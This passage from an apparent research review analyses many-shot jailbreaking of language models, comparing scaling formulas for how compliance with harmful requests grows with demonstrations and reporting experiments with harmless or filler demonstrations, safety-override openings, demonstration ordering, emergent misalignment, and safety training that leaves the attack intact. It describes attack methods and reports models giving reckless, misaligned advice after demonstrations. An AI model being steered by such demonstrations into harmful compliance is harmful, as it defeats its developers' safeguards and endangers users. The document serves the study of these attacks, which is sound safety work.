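Intervening on the network is a more promising way to test for a shared cause than comparing the curves' shapes. If changing one component altered the curves for jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning in the same way, that would be evidence of shared mechanisms, whatever formula the curves follow. If the change flattened one curve and left the other unchanged, that would suggest that at least some of the mechanisms are separate.

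Plotting the NLL of each question separately, using many random prompts for each, could test the averaging explanation. If averaging over questions creates the power law, each question's curve should bend downwards on log-log axes, and so should the curve for a group of questions with similar rates. If each question follows its own power law, its curve should be a straight line, and the cause would have to be in how the model handles a single question.

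## Whether the measured curves can choose between rival formulas

The published many-shot curves are averages over questions, so researchers have had to compare formulas on those averages. In the most direct comparison, Arora and colleagues derived a formula from Bayes' rule and tested it against three rivals, two of them from Anil and colleagues.

### The Bayesian scaling law

The derivation starts with a model that weighs several possible tasks. Each task has a prior, rho, and gives some probability P to the examples in the prompt. For simplicity, Arora and colleagues treat all the demonstrations as identical. After n of them, Bayes' rule has multiplied each task's prior by P^n, and the model predicts the next example by averaging P over the tasks with these new weights. With one task that fits the examples (+) and one that doesn't (-), the probability of the next example is

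p(n) = [rho+ (P+)^(En+1) + rho- (P-)^(En+1)] / [rho+ (P+)^(En) + rho- (P-)^(En)]

The formula has three kinds of constant:

- The prior rho+ is the probability of the fitting task before any demonstrations.
- The per-example probabilities P+ and P- are how likely each task makes the answer. The curve ends at P+.
- The learning efficiency E is how much one demonstration counts. With E = 0.1, ten demonstrations count as one full observation. (The paper calls it K, which already stands for the floor of the power law.)

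Dividing one task's weight by the other's gives

log odds = log(rho+/rho-) + n E log(P+/P-)

This is the two-persona model again, with E log(P+/P-) as the evidence per demonstration. Suppose the prior is 1 in 1,000, P+ is 0.9, P- is 0.01 and E is 0.1. Each demonstration then adds 0.45 nats of evidence, and the probability of the answer rises from 1.1% with no demonstrations to 8% after ten, 80% after twenty and 90% after forty.

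The formula uses only priors and probabilities, so a "task" in this law can equally be a persona. Arora and colleagues fit it to personality tests by treating psychopathic and non-psychopathic answers as two tasks. A good fit therefore doesn't show whether a model infers a task or a persona.

The table lists the four formulas as expressions for the NLL.

| Formula | NLL | Constants per task |
|---|---|---|
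| Power law | C n^(-alpha) + K | 3 |
| Bounded power law | C (1 + n/n_c)^(-alpha) + K | 4 |
| Logistic | C / (1 + (n/n_c)^alpha) + K | 4 |
| Bayesian | -log p(n) | 3, plus E |

The logistic formula is an S-curve in the logarithm of n. It differs from the bounded power law only in whether the 1 is added before or after the power alpha is taken, so the two are identical when alpha is 1. Both start at a finite height, unlike the plain power law. The Bayesian curve also starts at a finite height, but it approaches its floor exponentially, much faster than the others. The formulas therefore disagree most at the two ends of the curve.

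### Results on synthetic data

For the first test, Arora and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on the kind of artificial data Xie and colleagues had designed. Five equally common random processes produced strings of symbols. Each test prompt contained many short strings from one process, and the researchers recorded the probability the network gave to the last symbol of each string.

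They measured the typical gap between predicted and observed probabilities and divided it by the average observed probability, so an error of 0.05 means the typical gap is 5% of that average. They also fitted each formula to the first part of a curve and tested it on the rest. These are the errors averaged over five network sizes.

| Share of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power | Logistic | Bounded |
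|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.081 | 0.114 |
| First 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.057 |
| First 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| First 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| All of it | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.027 |

The formulas fit the whole curve about equally well. The Bayesian law predicts best when fitted to only the first 5%, but the power law is slightly ahead when 10% is used. An advantage that disappears so quickly is weak evidence that the networks are Bayesian.

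The two formulas with four constants per task predicted poorly from the first 5% of the curves, which suggests overfitting. Only another version of the Bayesian law did worse, with an error of 0.182. That version has 31 constants for the five processes, compared with 16 in the main version, and it fitted the full curves almost as well as any formula, with an error of 0.027. A close fit to a full curve is therefore weak evidence for a formula.

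### Results on real models

Arora and colleagues then tested seven chat models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They gave the same models both harmful and benign demonstrations, which the 2024 comparison had not done. The benign datasets were CREAK and LogiQA, and the others were three personality tests and a set of harmful requests from HarmBench. For each model and dataset, they built 50 prompts and left out the last tenth of the context window, where many models deteriorate.

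The average errors were 0.160 for the logistic formula, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the plain power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but the logistic formula's error was significantly lower than the Bayesian law's.

This small spread comes mostly from one case, HarmBench with Gemma 7B, where the Bayesian and logistic laws each had an error of 0.42, compared with 0.58 for the bounded power law and 0.63 for the plain one. Without that case, the four averages would lie between 0.153 and 0.156, and the Bayesian law would no longer beat the power law.

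All four formulas fitted HarmBench badly. Their errors there averaged 0.62 to 0.66, compared with about 0.05 on the personality tests, 0.07 on CREAK and 0.12 on LogiQA. For Gemma 2B, the typical error on HarmBench was larger than the average probability. The measurement may be part of the reason. Every harmful answer in the prompts began with the same three words, and the researchers recorded only the probability of those words. A model could give them a higher probability by copying the repeated opening, whether or not it would go on to give a harmful answer.

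One result hints that harmful and benign curves differ. On the personality tests, the bounded power law had a lower error than the plain one in all twelve fits to Llama models, whereas on CREAK their errors were nearly equal. The personality curves may have a flat start that the plain power law can't reproduce. But the bounded version has an extra constant and can closely match the plain one, so it should rarely fit worse.

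The measured curves don't justify rejecting the toy averaging model of Anil and colleagues. Arora and colleagues argue that the model must be wrong because it predicts only a plain power law, while formulas with a finite start fit real models better. But few of the differences in fit are significant, and the version of the toy model with a start token predicts a bounded power law.

Overall, they conclude more cautiously that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it, since formulas with no Bayesian basis fit equally well.

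### What the fitted parameters suggest

If the Bayesian law is roughly right, we should be able to use its constants to learn what safety training changes. Arora and colleagues could check some of these constants in the synthetic experiments. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as expected for five equally common processes, and longer demonstrations had a higher learning efficiency.

They then trained the networks further to favour one of the five processes, using supervised fine-tuning, which trains a network on examples of the desired output. After enough training, the prior shifted abruptly towards the favoured process, and larger networks needed more training to reach this point. Fine-tuning also lowered the per-example probabilities of the other processes, but small amounts of it changed mostly the prior.

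Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a network on pairs of outputs, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. DPO changed the per-example probabilities of all five processes and even lowered the probability of the favoured process. This can happen because DPO rewards only the gap in likelihood between the two outputs, which can widen while both become less likely. All four formulas fitted worse as DPO continued, so their constants became less trustworthy.

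Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version, with its base model. The chat version had a lower fitted prior for the harmful requests and for the three malign personalities, but it still moved towards the unsafe behaviour when given enough demonstrations. They conclude that instruction training reduces the prior for harmful behaviour but leaves the model able to learn it in context.

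The second half of this conclusion is sound, but other constants changed as well as the prior:

| Dataset | Efficiency E, base model | Efficiency E, chat model |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 |

The per-example probabilities on the personality tests also rose, from 0.53–0.63 in the base model to 0.98–1.00 in the chat model. On HarmBench, the probability fell from 0.85 to 0.39.

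A lower E doesn't necessarily mean slower learning, because the evidence per shot also depends on the ratio of P+ to P-. The chat model may separate the two kinds of answer more sharply, which would make up for a smaller E. But the fits don't support the stronger claim that training changed only the prior.

### Probabilities and negative log-likelihood

Anil and colleagues proposed the power law for the NLL, but Arora and colleagues calculated their errors on probabilities. When the answer is very unlikely or nearly certain, errors in probability barely change even if the NLL changes a lot. The same is true of the correlations that Bigelow and colleagues reported.

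They therefore come mainly from the middle of the S-curve, where all four formulas can take much the same shape. The test gives little weight to the two ends, where the formulas differ most. Formulas that tie on this measure might not tie on the NLL.

The personality tests would be a good place to check, since the NLL of a one-word answer can fall a long way. The researchers recorded a probability for every demonstration in these runs, so they could recalculate the errors on the NLL without rerunning the models.

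### Curves that cover too little range

The NLL doesn't help to choose between formulas if it hardly changes. The table compares four formulas that pass exactly through both ends of a hypothetical curve, which falls from 560 at one demonstration to 400 at 64. That drop spans the full height of Anil and colleagues' plot for malicious requests.

| Formula | NLL at 1 | NLL at 8 | NLL at 64 | NLL at 4,096 |
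|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, K = 0, alpha = 0.08 | 560 | 473 | 400 | 286 |
| Power law, K = 200, alpha = 0.14 | 560 | 468 | 400 | 311 |
| Power law, K = 300, alpha = 0.23 | 560 | 461 | 400 | 338 |
| Straight line in log n | 560 | 480 | 400 | 240 |

The last formula is not a power law, and it must eventually fail because it predicts a negative NLL for very long prompts. But it stays within 1.4% of the first power law between 1 and 64 demonstrations, so nobody could tell the two apart on a plot without error bars. The exponent is just as uncertain, because raising the floor from 0 to 300 nearly triples the exponent but moves the curve by less than 3%.

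An NLL that changes by less than a factor of two therefore can't distinguish a power law from other slowly falling functions. The malicious-request curves are compatible with a power law, but also with many of these alternatives.

The psychopathy curves are much better evidence because their NLL falls by orders of magnitude, enough to distinguish a power law from a single exponential. But a suitable mixture of exponentials, such as the gamma mixture, also averages to a power law, so these curves don't show how the NLL falls on each question.

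### Statistical tests between formulas

Researchers in other fields often choose between formulas with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how badly a formula fits and adds a penalty for each constant. A lower AIC is better, and a formula whose AIC is lower by d has e^(d/2) times as much support from the data.

The test can be decisive when the data cover a wide enough range. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) compared a power law with an exponential, each with two constants, on data about the depth of reasoning problems. The power law fit better in all five settings, by at least 13.9, or about 1,000 to 1. The exponential clearly overshot the data at large depths.

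Short curves give less reliable answers. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) applied the test to 213 short runs of toy systems that discover equations. The test selected a stretched exponential for 49% of them, a straight line for 22%, a power law for 16% and a log-normal curve for 13%. A similar criterion with a different penalty selected the power law for 22%. In five much longer runs, a power law with an added saturation term ranked first every time. The short runs hadn't reached the point where saturation begins, so they couldn't determine the extra constant.

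The result also depends on which formulas are compared. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) compared four formulas for how a model's error falls with more training data. A power law whose slope gradually changes did best, and a comparison of only a plain power law and one with a floor would have missed it.

AIC in its usual form treats the errors at different points as independent, but neighbouring points on many-shot curves come from the same prompts. If the curve is slightly too high at 50 demonstrations, it is probably too high at 51. Treating the points as independent would make the choice of formula look more certain than it is. Researchers could avoid this by resampling whole prompts and repeating the fit each time.

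### Fits from 2025 and 2026

No later work appears to have repeated the comparison of rival formulas on harmful and benign demonstrations in one model. Bigelow and colleagues came close by fitting their belief-dynamics formula to harmful personas and relabelled sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, but they didn't test rival formulas. They also note that their formula fits averages of the model's behaviour better than the raw data. Dai and Patel help explain the gap by observing that jailbreak studies mostly use only harmful demonstrations, while studies of how in-context learning works usually cover general tasks or personas.

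*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested the Bayesian law's assumption that evidence grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations. It used benign tasks designed to control how informative each demonstration was. From 1 to 64 demonstrations, the evidence for the right task grew along an almost perfectly straight line, with a slope within 0.8% of the predicted value.

However, they calculated this evidence from the known probabilities of the tasks, not from a language model's behaviour. A sum of independent contributions should grow this way, so the result mostly confirms that the tasks worked as designed. They report that a trained model's behaviour was also consistent with the theory, but this test did not include harmful demonstrations.

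*EdgeBench* (2026) reports a successful forecast outside in-context learning from demonstrations. It tracked five AI models as they learned from feedback on 134 tasks over 12 hours. A logistic curve in the logarithm of time fitted the average performance very well, and when fitted to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the rest to within one performance point. But 12 hours is less than twice 6.5, and many smooth curves would still be close together at that distance. The paper also reports that the curve emerges from a population of tasks, so even an accurate forecast of the average may not describe learning on any one task.

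### What a decisive comparison needs

A better test would use one model and harmful and harmless questions that all have one-word answers. This would remove the differences in model and answer length that complicate the 2024 comparison. Each question would also need its own NLL curve, as in a test of the averaging explanation.

The researchers would need longer prompts, too. Suppose a question's NLL falls from 1 at 32 demonstrations to 0.5 at 64. A power law and an exponential can both fit these points, but their predictions soon diverge as the number of demonstrations grows.

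| Demonstrations | NLL, power law | NLL, exponential | Probability, power law | Probability, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 64 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 61% | 61% |
| 256 | 0.125 | 0.008 | 88% | 99% |
| 1,024 | 0.03 | 0.0000000005 | 97% | 100% |

The formulas' NLLs differ by a factor of 16 at 256 demonstrations, and that factor keeps growing as demonstrations are added. Their probabilities differ by 11 percentage points at 256, and that gap then shrinks. Longer prompts therefore help distinguish the formulas much more if researchers measure the NLL rather than the probability.

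Prompts of this length are feasible. A million-token window would hold about 3,000 demonstrations of the same length as the malicious ones that Anil and colleagues used. Yes-or-no questions are much shorter, so the supply of different questions may run out before the window is full.

Finally, the researchers should fit each formula to the early part of a curve and fix its predictions before looking at the rest. The held-out part should extend several times further than the fitted part, and they should calculate the error on the NLL. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest using NLL curves to forecast how a model would respond to prompts longer than its context window allows. Testing such forecasts on a model with a longer window would show whether the formula is reliable enough for this.

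The harmful and harmless questions would also need to be similarly varied. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* describes a learner that masters each kind of situation after one example. Its learning curve is a power law when some kinds are much rarer than others, but an exponential when all M kinds are equally common, because the share it hasn't met after n examples is then about e^(-n/M). Different curves for harmful and harmless questions could therefore reflect the choice of questions instead of a difference in how the model learns.

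## What happens when the demonstrations are changed

Changing what the demonstrations contain is a more direct way than curve fitting to test whether a model has learned a task or inferred a persona. Both can produce the same curve, so a fit can't distinguish them. Researchers have changed the topic, replaced harmful requests with harmless ones or with filler text, and given wrong answers instead of right ones.

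### What each view predicts

On the task view, a model learns how questions map to answers, so the effect of a demonstration depends on that mapping. A broad rule, such as "answer every question in full", would help with a request about fraud, but a narrow rule, such as "write the prejudiced essay", wouldn't.

On the persona view, each demonstration is evidence about the speaker, and the speaker stays the same when the topic changes. A demonstration affects the inference only if one persona is more likely than another to have produced it. A compliant assistant and a refusing one would both explain how to bake bread, so in the two-persona model the likelihood ratio is 1 and the log odds don't change.

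| Change to the demonstrations | Task learning | Persona inference |
|---|---|---|
| Another harmful topic | Helps only if the learned rule covers the final request | Helps, because the speaker is the same |
| Harmless requests, answered helpfully | Helps only if the rule is "answer everything" | No help, and possibly a hindrance |
| Harmful requests, answered wrongly | The model should also answer wrongly | The model should still be willing to answer |

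These predictions are less firm than they look in the table, because both views can be stated narrowly or broadly. A view based on a broad task leads to much the same predictions as one based on a general persona.

### Demonstrations on another topic

Anil and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind on Claude 2.0. The final request always came from their deception category. The attack failed when all the demonstrations came from the discrimination category, but when they came from every category except deception, the attack worked about as well as it did with demonstrations of deception.

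The failure is a problem for the simplest persona theory. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) treat a model as a mixture of one harmful and one safe distribution, much as Wolf and colleagues do, and derive nearly the same formula, with demonstrations in place of sentences.

The derivation assumes that neither distribution's answers depend on the earlier conversation. The demonstrations only show which distribution is in use, so their topic can't matter. Wei and colleagues found some evidence for this when a few demonstrations, not necessarily on the same subject as the request, got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 81% of a benchmark. But under the derivation's assumptions, a long run of discrimination demonstrations should also have elicited deception from Claude 2.0, and it didn't.

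A theory with more than one harmful persona can explain the result. Suppose the model considers three speakers. The first refuses all harmful requests. The second, with a prior of 1 in 1,000, answers discriminatory requests but no other harmful ones. The third, with a prior of 1 in 100,000, answers anything. Discrimination demonstrations soon rule out the first speaker, but the other two predict them equally well, so the second stays 100 times as likely as the third. The model then complies with about 1% of deception requests, however many such demonstrations the prompt contains. Demonstrations about violence or illegal goods would rule out the second speaker too, leaving only the third.

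The same arithmetic works if we replace the three speakers with three rules, because varied demonstrations eliminate narrow rules just as they eliminate narrow personas. So the test is good evidence that the model learns something broader when the examples are more varied, but it doesn't show whether the model learns a task or a disposition.

The result also comes from a single pairing of topics, and deception turned out to be a favourable case. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues left out each of the four categories in turn. The attack weakened in most cases, although it still improved steadily with more demonstrations. Some of what the model learns is therefore specific to the topic.

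The form of the answers may matter as well as their topic. In the paper's sample answers, the discrimination answer is an argued paragraph, while the answers for the other three categories are numbered instructions. If this is typical, discrimination demonstrations would teach the model to argue for an opinion, which would help little with a request that calls for a plan. One sample per category is weak evidence, but a test that held the form of the answers constant would be easy to run.

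The separate replication on HarmBench is consistent with the appendix. Taking all the demonstrations from the final request's category increased the success rate, especially in shorter prompts. However, the benchmark has too few requests per category to fill a long prompt, so the single-category prompts repeated some requests, which may have contributed to the increase.

Kim and colleagues got a different result with open models. Their prompts on single topics, such as crime, privacy or discrimination, generally worked as well as prompts with mixed topics. They suggest the source of the demonstrations may explain the disagreement, since theirs came from public datasets and those in the 2024 work came from a model without safety training. Their prompts also differed in another way, which matters even more for their results with harmless text.

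### Harmless demonstrations

Dai and Patel used mixed prompts to test whether a model learns a general rule of compliance. If it did, a helpful answer to a harmless request would count as much as an answer to a harmful one, and only the total number of demonstrations would matter. They rejected this hypothesis for all four models they tested, though the differences were small for GPT-OSS-20B.

They then kept the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32, added harmless ones, and fitted

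log odds of compliance = a + h log(H + 1) + b log(B + 1)

where H is the number of harmful demonstrations, B is the number of harmless ones, and a, h and b are constants. If b is zero, harmless demonstrations make no difference. The last column below converts b into the effect of adding 32 harmless demonstrations, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | b | Odds of compliance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
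| Gemma-4-31B | -0.201 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | -0.178 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | -0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 1.12 |

OLMo fits the prediction of the two-persona model, in which harmless answers don't favor either persona. In Llama and Gemma, harmless demonstrations made compliance less likely, even though they had nothing to do with safety. Dai and Patel suggest that these models infer a "helpful and harmless" persona from the demonstrations. If so, the models would treat a polite answer about cooking as slightly more likely to come from an assistant that refuses harmful requests than from one that complies.

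The toy averaging model from the 2024 work could explain the weaker attack without invoking a persona. If an attention head averages over all the demonstrations, adding 32 harmless ones to 32 harmful ones halves the weight of the harmful ones. This would weaken the attack whatever the head is averaging. Plain averaging doesn't explain the OLMo result, though, because the added demonstrations should have weakened the attack there too.

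An earlier version of OLMo did behave as if it had learned a general rule. After supervised fine-tuning but before direct preference optimization, its value of b was +0.092, so 32 harmless demonstrations multiplied the odds of complying with a harmful request by about 1.4. The effect disappeared after direct preference optimization. What a model learns from a helpful answer therefore seems to depend on its training, which may be why results differ across the four models.

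With no harmless demonstrations, the regression makes the odds of compliance proportional to (H + 1)^h. Once compliance is likely, the NLL of complying is close to 1 divided by the odds, so it falls as a power law with exponent h. A persona theory would therefore give the reported curve if evidence grew with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. But Dai and Patel used this form to find the sign of b and didn't compare it with alternatives, so their results don't show that evidence grows this way.

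The order of the demonstrations also matters. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last. Moving them to the start lowered compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. The two simple models, an equal average and a sum of independent evidence, can't explain this because neither depends on order. Giving recent demonstrations more weight could fix either model. On the persona view, this weighting makes sense because the person speaking might have changed.

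### Context length as a rival explanation

Kim and colleagues make the strongest case that prompt length alone weakens safety training, which would mean the content of the demonstrations hardly matters. They tested open models from the Llama and Qwen families on 50 clearly harmful requests, with five random orderings of each prompt.

To separate length from the number of demonstrations, one experiment filled the same 128,000 tokens with 128 long demonstrations, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. The success rate followed the length of the prompt much more closely than the number of demonstrations, n. This is hard to reconcile with a formula that depends only on n. With an exponent of 0.5 and K = 0, going from 128 to 2,048 demonstrations should cut the NLL to a quarter, even at the same prompt length.

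The result fits a persona theory better if a long demonstration counts for more than a short one. Wolf and colleagues, for example, measured evidence by the sentence, and a long answer has more sentences. A persona theory of this kind would also predict that length matters more than the number of demonstrations, provided the text is evidence about the speaker.

But much of the text that Kim and colleagues used was not evidence of this kind. They tried harmless questions and answers, essays, one demonstration repeated many times, and meaningless Latin-like filler, from which a model can't learn a rule about harmful requests or a fact about the speaker. In the Llama models, harmless question-and-answer pairs had a higher success rate than harmful ones, and filler often did at least as well as the harmful pairs. The Qwen models were generally more resistant to filler and repetition.

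In many cases, the attack success rate also peaked early, at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell as the prompt got longer, and rose again near the maximum length. It should not have fallen if the harmful demonstrations were steadily adding evidence for the model to use.

The main objection to these tests is that most of them, including all those with filler, opened with a text telling the model its safety rules no longer applied. With an ordinary instruction to be helpful, the models mostly resisted, though they complied more often near the maximum length. So the filler tests show that meaningless text can make a model more likely to obey an instruction that already asks for unsafe answers, not that such text teaches a model to comply.

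The instruction probably also explains why two studies of the same chat model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached opposite conclusions. Harmless demonstrations worked better than harmful ones in Kim and colleagues' study, which used the instruction, but weakened the attack in Dai and Patel's, which had no such instruction. When the instruction already makes the model more likely to comply, harmful demonstrations may do more to trigger its safety training than to increase compliance.

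A test on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no instruction tuning, supports this. Harmful demonstrations produced more unsafe answers than harmless ones, as expected. Harmless demonstrations produced more only in the chat version. A harmful demonstration may therefore act on a chat model both as an example of compliance and as a sign that the conversation is one the model's developers trained it to refuse.

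The other objection is that Kim and colleagues' uneven curves show success rates, so they don't contradict the power law, which describes the NLL. When they compared the two measures in Llama-3.1-8B, the NLL of harmful answers fell steadily as demonstrations accumulated, while the success rate stayed near zero for most prompt lengths. They conclude that the NLL is a poor guide to whether an attack works, which is fair for long answers.

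Prompt length can't be the whole explanation. The discrimination prompts that failed on Claude 2.0 had as many demonstrations as the varied ones that worked. In Llama and Gemma, adding harmless demonstrations weakened the attack even though it made the prompt longer. The rise near the maximum length could be a separate problem, since many models also get worse at ordinary tasks there.

### Bad advice that spreads to innocent questions

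Under the persona view, a model that infers a malicious or reckless assistant, and not just a compliant one, should also give bad advice on innocent questions. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when a model picks up one narrow bad behaviour and then behaves badly on unrelated matters. They first saw this after fine-tuning, but in *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning*, Afonin and colleagues (2026) reported that demonstrations alone can cause it.

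*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Afonin and colleagues attributed the effect to a conflict between staying safe and following the context. Instructions to prioritize the context made the effect stronger, which supports this explanation. The explanation doesn't require a persona, because a model can follow a pattern without inferring anything about who produced it.

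To find out what triggers the spread, Liu and colleagues presented the same harmful text in different ways. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, either as earlier answers in a series of prompts and responses or as excerpts from documents. Then they asked it 64 questions on other topics, such as the model's wishes or philosophy. They counted a reply as misaligned if a judge model rated it coherent and scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

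The reckless answers made about 30% of replies misaligned when given as demonstrations, but fewer than 1% when given as documents. The gap appeared in all ten sets of examples. Some of the 64 questions touched on money or physical risk, but removing them hardly changed the result. One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. Gemini recommended cutting off the person's social support to force them to adapt after it saw the demonstrations, but suggested learning the language gradually and building a community after it saw the documents.

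The persona view predicts this wide spread, which is hard to explain with a rule about finance. The lack of effect from third-party documents is also consistent with the persona view, because those documents are not evidence about the assistant. But a broad rule, such as "recommend the reckless option", would explain both results equally well.

Further tests with the financial advice are less favourable to persona inference.

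| Presentation of the same eight answers | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| A log of the assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in that style | 52.3% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in that style | 68.0% |

Without the request, an assistant's own earlier answers had little effect, even though they should be the best available evidence of its character. Real assistant turns in a conversation also had little effect, with at most 4.8% of replies misaligned. With the request, even documents that the assistant hadn't written had a large effect. Gemini seems to respond mainly to signs that it should continue a pattern, regardless of who produced it.

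The source of the harmful answers mattered more for Grok 4.1. With the request to continue, harmful answers in its own earlier turns made 35% of replies misaligned for finance and 19% for sports. When a software tool returned the same answers, under 2% of replies were misaligned. This fits persona inference better, because a tool's output isn't something the assistant said.

The request to continue didn't cause misalignment by itself, since safe documents of the same length produced none. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction following would explain this, because a model obeying the request would imitate whatever behaviour the document shows, harmful or safe. They therefore don't claim to have identified the mechanism.

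The effect is also absent in many models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. Several open Qwen and Mistral models didn't show it even with 128 demonstrations, mostly because they refused or became incoherent. In Gemini, the gap for financial advice was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts as refusals increased. By contrast, many-shot jailbreaking has little effect with eight demonstrations and a large one with a hundred or more, so the two effects may have different causes.

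The eight malicious demonstrations that Li and colleagues used made open models somewhat malicious in their replies to unrelated questions. These replies averaged 17 on a malice scale from 0 to 100, compared with 50 when the researchers simply told the models to be evil.

On average, this malice did not fade with distance from the insecure code used for fine-tuning, but models varied widely. Malice rose with distance in OLMo (a correlation of 0.77) and Gemma (0.72), but the correlation was only 0.23 in one Qwen model and almost exactly zero in another. A general persona should make a model about equally malicious everywhere, which would give a correlation near zero. The strong positive correlations may have a simpler explanation. The demonstrations were answers to conversational questions, so the prompts furthest from code may have been the most similar to the demonstrations, in which case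 the effect was strongest near the examples.

In the fine-tuning experiments, Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Training on the rewritten versions caused about half as much misalignment as training on the originals. Presentation, as well as content, seems to affect how much bad character a model picks up from either fine-tuning or demonstrations.

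All of this work used bad answers to innocent questions, whereas the usual many-shot attack shows an assistant obeying harmful requests. A closer test would put hundreds of the attack's demonstrations before innocent questions and check whether the model's advice becomes dangerous. If the model still answered innocent questions properly, it would be hard to distinguish the persona it had inferred from a rule to answer everything.

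### Wrong answers

On harmless tasks, researchers test whether a model learns the mapping in its demonstrations by giving it wrong or random labels. Dai and Patel recount that the early results were mixed. In 2022, Min and colleagues argued that correct labels often matter less than the set of possible labels, the kind of text and the prompt's format. Yoo and colleagues replied that year that correct labels can matter a great deal, depending on the model's size and the prompt's design. In 2023, Pan and colleagues' distinction between recognising a task and learning a new mapping explained part of the disagreement. Bigelow and colleagues' rotated sentiment labels are a more recent example of a new mapping.

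The equivalent test for jailbreaking would use demonstrations in which the assistant complies with harmful requests but gives wrong or useless answers. Researchers would score the final reply separately on whether the model tried to help and whether its answer was any good.

| Final reply | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Willing and accurate | The model recognised that it should answer, and used its own knowledge |
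| Willing but useless | The model learned the mapping in the demonstrations, or inferred an incompetent speaker |
| A refusal | Willingness alone is weak evidence, and the content of the answers matters |

The first result would be evidence against the narrow form of task learning, in which the model copies the demonstrated mapping, but it would fit both task recognition and a compliant persona. The second would be harder to interpret, since a persona can be incompetent as well as compliant. The demonstrations would also be safer to share than the usual ones because they would contain no usable harmful information.

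Kim and colleagues came close to this test when they used meaningless question-and-answer pairs. In the Llama models, these pairs worked about as well as harmful demonstrations, or better, which suggests that accurate harmful answers weren't necessary. But the questions were meaningless too, so the prompt never showed an assistant complying with a harmful request, and it still included the instruction to ignore safety rules.

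Liu and colleagues gave Gemini demonstrations that answered harmless questions with common false beliefs. Gemini then gave misaligned replies to other questions 16 percentage points more often than when the same statements appeared in documents. The gap for Grok was 12.5 points. Wrong answers can therefore affect more than accuracy, as we would expect if the model inferred that the speaker was careless or dishonest. However, some of the effect might come from the scoring, because a judge could mark a confidently false reply as misaligned.

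A model can also copy the format of the demonstrated answers without becoming willing to answer. Dai and Patel began every demonstrated answer with the word "Answer:" and checked whether the model did the same. Llama-3.1-8B used the word in 87% of its refusals, while Gemma-4-31B almost never used it when refusing. In a model like Llama, each added demonstration could lower the NLL of a harmful answer that starts with "Answer:", even if the model remained just as likely to refuse.

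## Whether training can remove harmful learning and leave benign learning intact

If the same mechanism produces the power-law curves for many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning, training that weakens it should flatten both. A model that no longer learned from harmful demonstrations should then also learn less from demonstrations of translation or arithmetic.

But training could teach a model when to use a shared mechanism, which would flatten only the harmful curve. Suppose a model learns equally well from any demonstrations, so that the NLL of a one-word answer is 8 n^(-0.5) after n demonstrations. Safety training then adds a check that blocks 99% of harmful answers. This multiplies their probability by 0.01 and adds 4.6 to their NLL, so the harmful curve becomes 8 n^(-0.5) + 4.6. Between 1 and 64 demonstrations it falls from 12.6 to 5.6, and a straight line through those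 two points on a log-log plot gives an exponent of 0.2 instead of 0.5. The benign curve stays the same, so training seems to have slowed only harmful learning, although the model learns from demonstrations exactly as it did before.

Gemma-4-31B may have a check of this kind. It almost never copied the demonstrated format when it refused, but it copied an agreeable opening phrase in 52% of its compliant replies. Dai and Patel suggest that a refusal in Gemma overrides everything the model has learned from the prompt.

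### Safety training in the 2024 experiments

Anil and colleagues first tested ordinary safety training. They measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful answers at several points during supervised fine-tuning and during reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that a model of human preferences scores highly. The power law's intercept rose, but its exponent didn't fall.

They then trained on the attack itself. The prompts had one to ten demonstrations and covered all eight combinations of harmless or harmful demonstrated questions, demonstrated answers and final questions. The correct final answer was always harmless, so a model could do well by ignoring how the demonstrated assistant behaved. After up to about a billion tokens of this training, they tested prompts with up to 30 demonstrations. The intercept again rose and the exponent hardly changed.

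Training a smaller version of Claude 2.0 with reinforcement learning on attacks of up to ten demonstrations had the same effect on the harmful curves. Anil and colleagues conclude that a lasting defence must either lower the exponent or raise the floor K, but they saw no significant change in K. They say a qualitatively different kind of fine-tuning might work, but expect it to be hard to do without side effects.

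All of these tests used long answers, whose NLL also depends on the wording, so the constant slope is less informative than it looks. For example, training could stop demonstrations from affecting the model's willingness to comply, while the model still picks up the style of the answers.

| | Before training, 1 demonstration | Before training, 64 | After training, 1 | After training, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
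| Willingness part | 5.5 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Wording part | 500 | 470 | 500 | 470 |
| Total NLL | 505.5 | 471 | 512 | 482 |

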